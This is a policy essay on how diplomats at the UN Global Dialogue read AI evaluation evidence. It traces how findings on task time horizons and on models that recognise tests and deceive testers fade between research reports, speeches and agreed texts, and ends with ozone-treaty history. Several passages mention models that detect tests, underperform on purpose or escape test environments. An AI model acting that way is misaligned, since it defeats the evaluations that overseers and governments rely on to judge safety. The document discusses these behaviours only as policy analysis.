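An often cited figure is that 118 countries are outside the main discussions on AI governance. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains the count, which covers seven initiatives from 2019 to 2024: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the Council of Europe convention. The 118 countries are party to none of them.

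Only 75 of the UN's 193 members belonged to any of the seven initiatives, but membership doesn't show how well a state can use technical evidence. A state that signed the Bletchley Declaration may employ nobody who can read a test report, and a state outside all seven may have excellent computer scientists. The count is also out of date. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers, came to the Global Dialogue in Geneva. If all 163 countries are UN members, at least 88 of them had belonged to none of the seven initiatives, though attending doesn't show that they can use the evidence either.

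The UN Panel writes that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. In its executive summary, the Panel writes only that "many" advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These are different skills, but a delegate who reads only the summary may think that rich countries are better equipped than the Panel believes. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) write in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many states have no infrastructure for safety tests.

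Reading a test report is much easier than running the test. One person who knows some statistics and has enough time can ask how many attempts the model had and whether the safeguards were on. A small mission to the UN may not have even one such person, because the diplomat who covers AI often covers several other subjects too.

The shortage will matter more for the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments negotiated no text at the first, which Camelli and de Mooij describe as a non-negotiating format. For the second, the co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea have to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

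### Whom delegates rely on instead

Delegates who can't assess a finding have to decide whether to trust the person presenting it. An experiment in a legislature in the American South shows how this can work. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, met about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus and briefed them on real bills, randomly assigning who received which information. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed him, the legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues, and when those colleagues changed their minds, others followed.

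If diplomats behave the same way, an expert would need to brief only the few delegations that others trust, such as the coordinator of a regional group, rather than all 193. But a mistake by one of those delegations would also spread, and a company that persuaded one would gain many votes at once.

Policymakers give particular weight to local experts' recommendations. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes for raising enrolment. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, even though most such programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points in total. They would accept a similar reduction, 6.4 points, if the evidence came from their own country.

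For AI, negotiators' preference for evidence from their own country is only partly justified. A model that can write attack code in London can also write it in Nairobi, so a Kenyan delegate has little reason to discount a British test of that ability. But safeguards work less well in some languages, so a delegate is right to ask whether anyone has tested them in the languages spoken in their country.

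Many delegates also depend on AI companies. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an international coalition on digital rights, told the UN that most countries in the global South have limited capacity to check AI vendors' claims (CCG and GNI, 2026). Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms as well as governments, and that the firms' technical advantage gives them political influence.

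### Why governments put capacity-building first

ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that, of the groups behind about 1,500 submissions before the Geneva session, only governments put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because the form let respondents choose up to four of seven themes, so a government could choose both. A theme's rank presumably reflects how many respondents chose it, not how much they cared about it. The question also asked about priorities for "active engagement by your entity", and the OECD (2026) said it chose themes based on what it could contribute. A ministry in a country without AI laboratories might choose capacity-building for the same reason and still consider safety the more important global problem.

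Respondents also meant different things by safety. CCG and GNI chose both themes and explained why, but they wanted safety work to move beyond frontier risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, and to prioritize cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. So a vote for safety wasn't necessarily a vote for more attention to catastrophic risk. It wasn't simply a rich-country vote either. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. However, the published results do not show how respondents in each region voted.

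A finding about a frontier model can easily look irrelevant to a government with no frontier developer. If a test shows that a new American model can break into company networks, officials in Washington can ask the developer to delay the release, but officials in a small African state cannot, and they may have no agency that could turn the warning into advice for local banks. They can reasonably ask for staff, training and computing power first, because without these they can do little with a warning.

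Capacity-building can also include safety. The UN Panel lists several ways to build capacity, including national and regional AI safety institutes and secondments of technical experts to regulators. The United Nations Foundation reported that the message from early consultations, at the diplomats' breakfast in New York in February 2026, was that governments did not want to choose between innovation and safety.

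The case for putting capacity first is weaker if it means postponing work on frontier risks. The Panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it is less able to limit the damage. Attackers can use a model against any country, and British tests suggested that downloadable models may be only about four months behind closed ones on some cyber tasks. A state without a developer can't stop such a model from being built, but it can prepare its hospitals and banks for attacks.

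Aneja and Gupta object to the access-first view for a different reason, arguing that it treats more AI as good in itself and obscures who profits. The word "capacity" is also vague enough to cover cheap cloud services and courses in using a company's product, neither of which would help a delegation read an evaluation. In their summary of the Geneva session, the co-chairs partly address this by calling for capacity and "not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

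### Climate negotiators and the forecasts

The best evidence on how negotiators read science comes from the 2015 climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested 217 policymakers there, interviewing each in person. The policymakers represented over 100 countries, and more than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

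Participants first gave a probability for each of four ranges of global warming by 2100: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C, and more than 4°C. Only 18% of respondents gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the numbers. The median probability for less than 2°C was 8%, although the conference agreed to keep warming "well below 2°C".

The interviewers then showed the participants what the major climate models predicted for one emissions path, and asked for new estimates that assumed this path. About 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change any of their four estimates. On average, the policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. A comparison group of 140 European business students, who had trained for a mock climate negotiation, started from similar estimates but moved further towards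 the forecasts. Active negotiators' final estimates were further from the forecasts than those of the other policymakers.

Bosetti and colleagues offer several explanations and cannot tell which is right. One is that policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than students were, with a median of 5 against 4 on a seven-point scale. But among the active negotiators, the more confident ones were no further from the forecasts than the rest. Negotiators may instead have hesitated to give an answer that conflicted with their country's position. Or, if they doubted that governments would follow the emissions path, they may have estimated how warm the world would really get, which would reflect expertise rather than stubbornness.

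The experiment also tested three charts, each with a box containing the middle 90% of the forecasts and a line for the mean. The first showed nothing else, the second added dots for the models outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the third chart gave answers closer to the forecasts in three of the four temperature ranges, all except warming above 4°C. The students' answers did not depend on the chart, so testing a chart only on students may not show how it affects negotiators. Asking negotiators which chart they trust wouldn't help much either, because they rated all three equally credible.

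### Words, margins of error and stories

Many findings reach delegates in words rather than charts. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu, who also worked on the Paris experiment, and three colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on 25 samples of the public from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. They might read "very likely" (at least 90%) as something like 70%, and "very unlikely" as much more probable than intended. Putting the numerical range next to the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Negotiators who have worked with the IPCC's definitions for years may do better than the public, but AI has no agreed set of terms for delegates to learn.

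Numerical results can also be misread. In experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, Vivalt and Coville (2023), *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of development programmes. The policymakers were initially more optimistic and more certain about the programmes than the others, although they said they knew less about them. Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and confidence intervals had relatively little effect on their beliefs. A negotiator who reads evidence this way would remember that Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but forget how imprecise that result is.

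Policymakers seem to notice the size of a study. In *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019), which involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn research results, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and valued larger studies more. Nakajima (2021) found the same preference among American education officials, who also preferred studies from places like their own but did not prefer experiments to weaker kinds of evidence.

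These results suggest that stating the number of attempts is a simple way to convey how uncertain an AI test result is. "Ten attempts" will probably make a delegate more cautious than "95% confidence interval: 7–65%", although both show that the result is imprecise. But judging tests by their size can also mislead delegates, because a benchmark with thousands of easy questions looks more impressive than a small trial that measures whether novices can do something dangerous with a model's help.

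Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive expert information, a story or a general message about the think tank. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, and less with the general message. Engagement measures interest, but a legislator can click on a link without understanding or believing the material it leads to.

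*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A vivid account of an AI agent that escaped its test environment might get a minister to read a report, but it could also make the minister suspect that the scientists are campaigning.

### What carries over to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how diplomats who negotiate about AI interpret evaluation results. The habits found in research on climate and schools, such as clinging to earlier beliefs and ignoring margins of error, probably occur in other fields too. But diplomats negotiating about AI receive different evidence and are in a different situation.

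In Paris, participants saw forecasts of a single quantity from many climate models. Negotiators working on AI often see one test of one model. The developer ran or at least permitted the test, and a newer model may replace the tested one within months. Negotiators therefore have better reason to weight their own beliefs above such a result than above the climate forecasts.

Negotiators on AI may also be easier to persuade than climate negotiators were. By 2015, governments had been holding climate talks for two decades, and many negotiators in Paris that year had firm views. Many AI delegates are new to the subject. If they hold their views less firmly, both good evidence and misleading company briefings will sway them more.

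What counts as good news is also less obvious for AI tests than for school programmes. A school programme that raises enrolment is good news for everyone involved. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would please a ministry that promotes AI, but a security agency might prefer a high score because it would help its budget. The bias that Vivalt and Coville found could therefore push two delegations in opposite directions.

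A confidence interval covers less of the uncertainty in AI than many readers would assume. The interval around 3 successes in 10 attempts allows for luck, but not for a model that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose, or for a simulated network that differs from real ones. Different laboratories can also get different scores from the same model. Vivalt mentions in *Variance neglect* that readers might also neglect differences between studies, but her experiments with Coville dealt only with confidence intervals.

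A negotiator who understands the evidence perfectly may still not change a negotiation. These experiments mostly recorded what individuals believed or preferred, but diplomats act on instructions, so a delegate who learns something at the talks still has to convince a ministry at home.

### One finding in two versions

The British test of Mythos Preview shows how much the format could matter. A drafter might summarise it like this:

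> Advanced AI models are likely to be able to attack weakly defended company networks.

A longer version could give the results:

> British testers gave a new AI model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network without active defenders. It succeeded three times. No earlier model had completed the attack. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

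Budescu's results suggest that delegates would read "likely" in the short version as closer to an even chance than the drafter meant. They would also have to guess whether it is the existence of such models that is likely, or the success of any given attack. Two delegations could easily agree on the sentence with quite different dangers in mind, which would make it hard to use afterwards.

The long version removes that ambiguity, but it won't lead every reader to the same conclusion. Suppose a delegate expected such attacks to succeed 5% of the time, and the test result is 30%. If the delegate gives the result a weight of 40% and the earlier belief 60%, the new estimate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. That is a sensible compromise after only ten attempts. After a thousand, the evidence would justify moving almost all the way to 30%, but a delegate who pays little attention to precision might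 still stop at 15%.

Drafters could show how few attempts there were with a row of ten marks, three of them filled in. The most effective chart in Paris offers only weak support here for showing individual results, because each of its dots stood for a different climate model, while ten attempts by one AI model are closer to a single dot. Printing several institutes' results side by side, such as the three different scores from the first joint exercise's reading test, would be a better equivalent.

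Neither version explains what the finding means for a country without a frontier developer, which is the information its government would find most useful. Another sentence could explain that any organisation with a similar network is exposed, wherever the developer is based, and name the first protective steps. Repeating the test on a network typical of the delegates' own region would be even more persuasive, if they value local evidence as much as the policymakers in Vivalt, Coville and KC's experiment did.

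The long version is more than three times as long as the short one, and the request at the breakfast in New York was for clear priorities over exhaustive detail. The long version would fit in a briefing note. A declaration might have room only for its first two sentences, but delegates would still learn more from those than from the short version.

These are predictions from other fields, but the organisers of the New York session in May could test them with little effort. They could give each delegate one version of the evidence at random, then ask how often the attack succeeds and what the delegate's government should do about it. Bosetti and colleagues did something similar with 217 people at a much larger conference.

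## How much of the science ends up in the agreed texts?

Many findings never make it from research papers into the texts that governments agree on, and others appear there in a different form. The time horizon is a good example to trace because both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel use it, and anyone can compare their wording with the original paper.

### How METR measures the time horizon

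METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons at two success rates, 50% and 80%. The measurement has four steps:

1. METR writes a set of tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take. A task that takes them an hour counts as a one-hour task, however fast the agent is.
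3. The agent attempts each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%.

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 15, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If 59 is rounded to 60, the logistic curve through those two points is:

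Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/60), where t is the human time in minutes

The model's success rate is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, on a 15-minute task and 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, on a four-hour task. To succeed 95% of the time, it would have to keep to tasks of about three minutes. That last figure is only a rough guide, because METR acknowledges in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that it had too little data to measure such high success rates with confidence. The claim that this model "can do one-hour tasks" is true only in the sense that it completes about half of them.

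METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The UN Panel's "every four to seven months" probably combines these two rates, which lead to very different results. A time horizon of one hour in February 2025 would reach 8 hours, a working day, by November 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 38 hours, almost a full working week, if it doubled every four months.

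METR cautions that its original tasks all involved software or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. It also found that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where they get no feedback on their progress or have to find information themselves.

A newer problem is that the best models now solve most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. The longest tasks in the original set took people 16 hours, and agents now often finish day-long ones, so the latest values are the least certain. The trend is more robust than any single value. At the measured growth rates, a 20% cut equals only one to two months of progress.

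### From half an hour to a billion people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents can reliably complete half-hour programming tasks, which appears to assume an 80% success rate. METR's 80% time horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, so the same agents would have succeeded half the time on tasks of two to three hours. The 80% threshold is more cautious and probably more useful to a ministry that wants to know what it can depend on. But a delegate who hears "half an hour" from one adviser and "three hours" from another may think the advisers disagree about the evidence.

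The UN Panel instead reported the rate of growth, still limiting the claim to certain software tasks. When Bengio presented its report in Geneva on 6 July, he said that progress had been "on some metrics doubling every few months" for several years, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He still limited the claim to some metrics, but did not specify what was doubling.

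António Guterres, who had opened the meeting that morning, summed up the Panel's findings as three warnings, about speed, power and truth. To illustrate speed, he said that the internet had taken 15 years to reach a billion people and that AI "got there in two". He also said that AI systems were writing code and making choices with less and less human oversight, but he gave no measure of how fast their abilities were growing.

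Adoption does not measure ability, because people can take up a technology quickly while it hardly improves, and a model can become much more dangerous without gaining users. The comparison also favours AI, because most people who tried a chatbot already had the internet. Still, the Panel's members also reported unusually fast adoption, so Guterres replaced one of their findings with another.

The transcript is automatic, so his exact words may differ slightly from the official text. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the written version of its statement in Geneva, opens with a sentence missing from the transcript of the speech. But a transcription error is unlikely to have turned task lengths into numbers of users.

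Speed then disappears. The Co-Chairs' Summary, which the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia wrote after the Dialogue, lists four areas of emerging convergence. As quoted by the UN Innovation Network, they are AI's promise and implications, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of the four mentions how fast AI is improving. The table compares the path of this finding with that of another, on models that recognise tests and deceive their testers:

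| Text or speech | How fast AI improves | Models that deceive their testers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Agents reliably do some half-hour programming tasks | Models have become better at telling tests from real use |
| UN Panel's report, July 2026 | Time horizon doubles every four to seven months for certain software tasks | A model that can recognise tests and deceive could underperform on purpose |
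| Panel's presentation in Geneva | Progress doubles every few months "on some metrics" | Models can hide their abilities or pretend to agree |
| Secretary-General's address | AI reached a billion people in two years | No mention |
| Four areas of convergence in the Co-Chairs' Summary | No mention | No mention |

### Which deception?

A scientist, rather than a diplomat, removed the uncertainty from the finding about deception before it was left out of the agreed texts. The UN Panel's report warns about what a model could do if it can both recognise a test and deceive. In Geneva, the computer scientist who presented the Panel's work on AI science told delegates that advanced systems can now detect tests and "execute active deception to pass validation". Listeners would probably conclude that such systems normally behave this way, which laboratory experiments have not shown.

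Bengio put it more carefully and added that such behaviour makes it increasingly difficult to evaluate models reliably, the point that matters most to negotiators.

Guterres warned that a lie produced with a machine can now persuade as well as the truth, and that people can dismiss real evidence as fake. This warning concerns people who deceive one another with AI, not models that deceive their testers. It closely follows the findings of the Panel's working group on human rights, information and democracy, which reported that false claims written by AI persuade people as well as true ones do. The warning therefore has a scientific basis, but a delegate who remembers only that "the Panel warned about deception" could easily confuse the two kinds of deception.

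In his address, Guterres called for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of the most advanced systems, but he did not explain that some models can detect when they are being tested. Without that explanation, governments might conclude that they only need to agree on which of the existing tests to use.

UN Geneva's *AI Governance*, a news story about the opening, is blunter and repeats the Panel's warning of "catastrophic harm" from AI, with or without malicious people behind it. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, called the Panel's preliminary report its "final report" at a press briefing that day. This made the science sound more final than it was.

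### Two findings that survived

Other parts of the Panel's work did reach the Co-Chairs' Summary, including those on harm to children. The Panel told delegates that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. Guterres called for a child safety pledge that no company would offer children an AI system without child-specific testing and independent oversight. The co-chairs included child protection in their third area of convergence.

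Estonia's co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, suggested at the press briefing that this was because states can put aside their ideological and political differences to protect children. But the co-chairs' wording was still weaker than what Guterres wanted. He wanted proof of safety before release, while they wrote that the protection of children "must be considered" throughout a system's life.

The concentration of computing power also carried over, as Guterres's second warning and as a basis for the co-chairs' second area of convergence, on divides between countries. Saudi Arabia's technology minister told the Dialogue that two countries hold 90% of "the compute today", along with the intellectual property. He didn't name a source, but the number may have come from the Panel, since it matches the Panel's combined figure for the American and Chinese shares of the largest AI clusters. If so, he dropped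 the limit to the largest clusters and added the claim about intellectual property.

The finding about concentration suits many governments because it supports their requests for funding, technology and a larger say. That doesn't make it wrong, but its inclusion in the agreed texts is little evidence that it is better established than the finding about deceptive models.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

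Summit declarations make it possible to compare what states agreed over several years with the science available at the time. The table covers the four summits and the G7 leaders' meeting of June 2026:

| Text | Science available | Risks it names | Testing | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | British government discussion paper | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; possibly "catastrophic" harm | Developers of the most powerful models have a strong responsibility to test them | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
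| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Interim Safety Report | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Governments will work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris statement, 2025 | First full Safety Report | Information integrity, market concentration, effects on work and the environment | Only notes earlier voluntary commitments | About 60, including China and India; the US and Britain refused |
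| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Second full Safety Report | Security and trust, in general terms | Voluntary cooperation | Nearly 90, including the US and China |
| G7 at Évian, 2026 | Second full Safety Report | Mainly harm to children | Safety by design for products that children use | The G7 members |

The Bletchley Declaration was about as strong as the science. The British government's discussion paper, published the week before the summit, described experts as divided over whether people could lose control of AI. The declaration referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and attributed part of the danger to problems of control and alignment. Its signatories thus accepted a possibility that many researchers still thought remote.

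The ministers in Seoul were more specific, recognising that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, including through "manipulation and deception". No later summit text comes as close to the research on models that deceive their testers. The ministers also agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit.

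The evidence on biological weapons and on models evading oversight then became stronger, largely through tests of OpenAI's o1. But the Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds and did not mention biological weapons or deceptive models. It praised the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, then discussed access, jobs, energy and the public interest.

France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and planned it around economic opportunity and public-interest AI, which probably explains much of that change. The group of signatories had also more than doubled since Seoul and now included China, which had not signed the Seoul text. Doubt about the science is a poor explanation, because the researchers had more evidence in Paris than in Seoul. Lack of space doesn't explain the change either, because the Paris statement covered several subjects that the Seoul ministers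 had barely touched.

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's statement. The Trump administration, which disliked international rules, had taken office three weeks before the summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. A British government spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

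A year later in New Delhi, India got both the United States and China to sign a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI, which rests on voluntary initiatives. It gained broad support by leaving out almost everything that a scientist could check. India's minister of state for external affairs later told the Geneva meeting that the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. These are compatible with the Safety Report, but a government could have endorsed all three without having read it.

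The G7 made the most concrete commitments, but on the narrower subject of child safety. Tanner and colleagues report that it committed in Évian to safety by design for children, to systems that adapt to a user's age, and to joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A chatbot might have to change its language when it talks to a child. The other discussions centred on supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Sharing incident information comes closest to the evidence on agents that evade controls. The summit ended about two weeks before the UN Panel published its report, so the leaders could only have used the Safety Report.

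France carried its priorities over to Geneva, where its delegate minister for AI put the protection of children online first in a list of five and referred to the G7's work. A host or an active delegation can thus improve a finding's chances of reaching the agreed text by making it a priority in another forum before the negotiation starts.

### What member states took up in Geneva

India raised the clearest objection to the Panel's work at the General Assembly's briefing on 19 June, 12 days before the report was published. According to UN Transcripts, India's representative said that risks and harms deserved rigorous examination but "should not become the sole focus", and asked the Panel to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit. India did not dispute a particular finding, and its intervention probably came too late to change much.

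Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, a group of developing countries, asked whether the Panel's report would contain concrete recommendations. Bengio replied that it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel and make it harder to stick to the evidence. The EU asked which misinterpretations or misuses of the findings would worry the co-chairs most, but Bengio and Maria Ressa did not get to this question in their first round of answers.

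On the first morning in Geneva, directly after the Panel's presentation, 29 speakers addressed the plenary on behalf of governments or groups of states. Only six mentioned the Panel or its work. None mentioned models that recognise when they are being tested, or any measure of how quickly AI agents are improving.

Most of the speeches had presumably been written in advance, and the report was only five days old. Most speakers also had only three minutes before the microphone shut off. Details may have come up on the second day, in the almost three-hour session on safety recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Aneja and Gupta observe that the conversations in Geneva, like the report, acknowledged a growing gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks. The report's general idea therefore reached the discussions without the measurements that support it.

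The speakers who did use the report mostly found support in it for what they already wanted. Uruguay's representative said it confirmed many concerns that developing countries had consistently raised, and cited the concentration of computing power and expertise. Spain's digital minister called for independent evaluation and shared standards, which was the conclusion closest to the Panel's work on testing. On the second day, Germany announced a national institute for AI safety and security that will evaluate advanced systems. Germany must have planned the institute before the report appeared, but it could help fill the gap in independent testing that the Panel describes.

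Some statements were hard to reconcile with the science. Zambia's representative, speaking for a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building, said the group starts from the premise that "AI is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology". Bengio had told the same audience that morning that no known technique can guarantee that AI will follow human instructions, norms or laws. The transcript may have recorded a goal as a fact, and the same speech called for countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data. If the transcript is accurate, however, the group assumed that AI is safe, which is what safety tests are meant to check.

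Côte d'Ivoire's minister cited "a recent study" according to which AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The consultancy PwC published that figure in 2017, long before today's general-purpose models. Because it is easy to remember and comes without a margin of error, it can take the place of newer research in a three-minute speech.

The American representative, Katie Strickland, accepted that governments know too little but drew a very different conclusion from the Panel's. She said industry is aware of the state and direction of AI development in a way that "Government is not". She concluded that voluntary cooperation was the only approach to AI security agile enough, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Panel treats the same gap in knowledge as a weakness, because it leaves the assurance of safety to developers' goodwill.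 More data about the models can't settle this disagreement, which is about how far to trust companies and how well governments could assure safety.

### Why a finding drops out

Some of the science is lost when the scientists agree on their own report. Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 people have to agree, they build towards the centre, and that the report would be the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The most contested findings needed the most evidence to be included. Bengio added that any member could have recorded a disagreement at the end of the report, but nobody did. Negotiators have less to remove from a cautious report, but it also gives them less reason to worry.

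The four areas of convergence don't mention that tests are unreliable. The need for brevity explains why METR's curve did not appear in a speech to ministers, but it doesn't explain this omission. The first area is a 43-word sentence that includes "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". A 19-word sentence would have covered the point about testing: "Some AI models can recognise a test, so a good result does not prove that a model is safe."

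A veto cannot explain the omission either, because the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves and states did not have to approve each sentence. Their task was to report what participants had said, and few of the national speeches in the plenary had touched on the subject, so even a faithful summary would cover the science incompletely. The recurring themes CADE found in the document, such as capacity, children's rights and cooperation, are close to those that ministers had stressed.

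For the time horizon, leaving out the number may have been the better choice. The number comes from software tasks, its latest values are sensitive to the method, and a declaration that included "doubling every seven months" could be out of date before the next meeting. But a drafter can keep the practical consequence without the number, for example by writing that AI agents can complete longer tasks each year and that governments should therefore review test results regularly.

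Reasonable scientific doubt is a less convincing reason for leaving deception out of the texts. Researchers disagree about how often models would deceive their testers outside the laboratory, but they can conclude that a reassuring test result may be misleading without settling that question. Ministers in Seoul also accepted a more alarming statement on weaker evidence. Politics is probably a bigger reason for the omission. A text that casts doubt on tests is awkward for governments that want to promote AI, for companies that cite their test results, and perhaps for the institutes that run the tests.

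States have not yet negotiated a common text in the Global Dialogue. When AFP asked whether Geneva would produce a joint statement, El Salvador's co-chair, Egriselda López, said the co-chairs would issue a summary. She said the summary and the Panel's report would form the basis for the common understandings that member states are to decide on in 2027. Drafters can therefore still add a finding that the summary omits, provided a delegation asks for it.

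## When has technical advice changed what states agreed?

The Geneva summary left out the finding about deceptive models, but technical experts have sometimes had much more influence on agreements between states. Engineers helped governments tighten the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and seismologists designed much of the monitoring for the nuclear test ban. Both cases help in judging what AI assessments have achieved so far.

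### Two theories of expert influence

Haas (1992), in the opening essay of a journal issue on expert advice, describes "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, a diagnosis of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Haas predicts that governments will turn to such a network when they are uncertain, for example after a crisis or a failed policy. The experts should have most influence when governments regulate a subject for the first time and have no firm views on it. The experts keep that influence by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats.

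Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can do. Agreement on the facts can even end a negotiation. In talks on commodity trade, better knowledge convinced governments that they had nothing to gain from cooperating, and the talks collapsed.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that advice must be relevant to the decision at hand, scientifically believable, and produced through a process its users consider fair. They predict that governments will ignore advice that falls too far short on any of these. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, failed because the states in the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions it answered. Improving one quality can also damage another. When officials help choose the questions, a report becomes more relevant but may look political.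 A follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that advice is more likely to work when institutions improve all three qualities together.

Haas's theory implies that the main obstacle to AI advice is that researchers disagree about the diagnosis, especially about loss of control. The theory of Cash and colleagues implies that even a unanimous report could fail to influence delegates who came to Geneva seeking computing power and training, or who thought that rich countries had chosen the questions.

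### The ozone treaty and its engineers

In 1985, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists could not yet clearly distinguish any damage CFCs caused to the ozone layer from natural changes, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999). But they predicted large ozone losses if emissions kept growing, and in 1987 states agreed in Montreal to freeze and then halve production and consumption of the main CFCs.

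The Montreal Protocol also required its parties to review these limits at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels. By July 1989, UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) had combined the findings of four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. It set out options for a working group that was to recommend amendments a month later, including keeping the existing limits and phasing out CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

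Earlier technical advice had worked against cuts in CFC use. In 1979, one American study concluded that the United States could reduce its use by at most 25% at any price, and another put the limit at 50%. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry's claims.

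The companies' incentives changed after states agreed in 1987 to halve CFC use, because firms that depended on CFCs now needed replacements quickly. The technology panel let their engineers work on the problem with competitors while protected from antitrust law. Working groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses judged whether a particular technique could replace a particular chemical. They often found that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and these findings usually proved right or slightly too cautious. Governments rarely disputed the results and kept giving the panel more work.

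Most members of these groups came from companies that used the chemicals. The organisers excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. They also chose members with overlapping expertise but opposed interests. An engineer whose firm sold one substitute might sit beside an advocate of another, and both faced users who would be harmed if the change came too fast. If anyone exaggerated, another member was therefore likely to notice and have a reason to object.

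The detailed written rules now in force came much later, when the parties adopted UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* in 2012. It requires members to disclose their interests every year and report changes within 30 days. Members may withhold confidential commercial information, but they must say they are doing so and stay out of all discussions on related topics. If talks fail to resolve a conflict of interest, three-quarters of the panel can exclude a member from part of its work. Reports must reflect minority views, and the panel forwards its committees' reports to governments with only agreed corrections.

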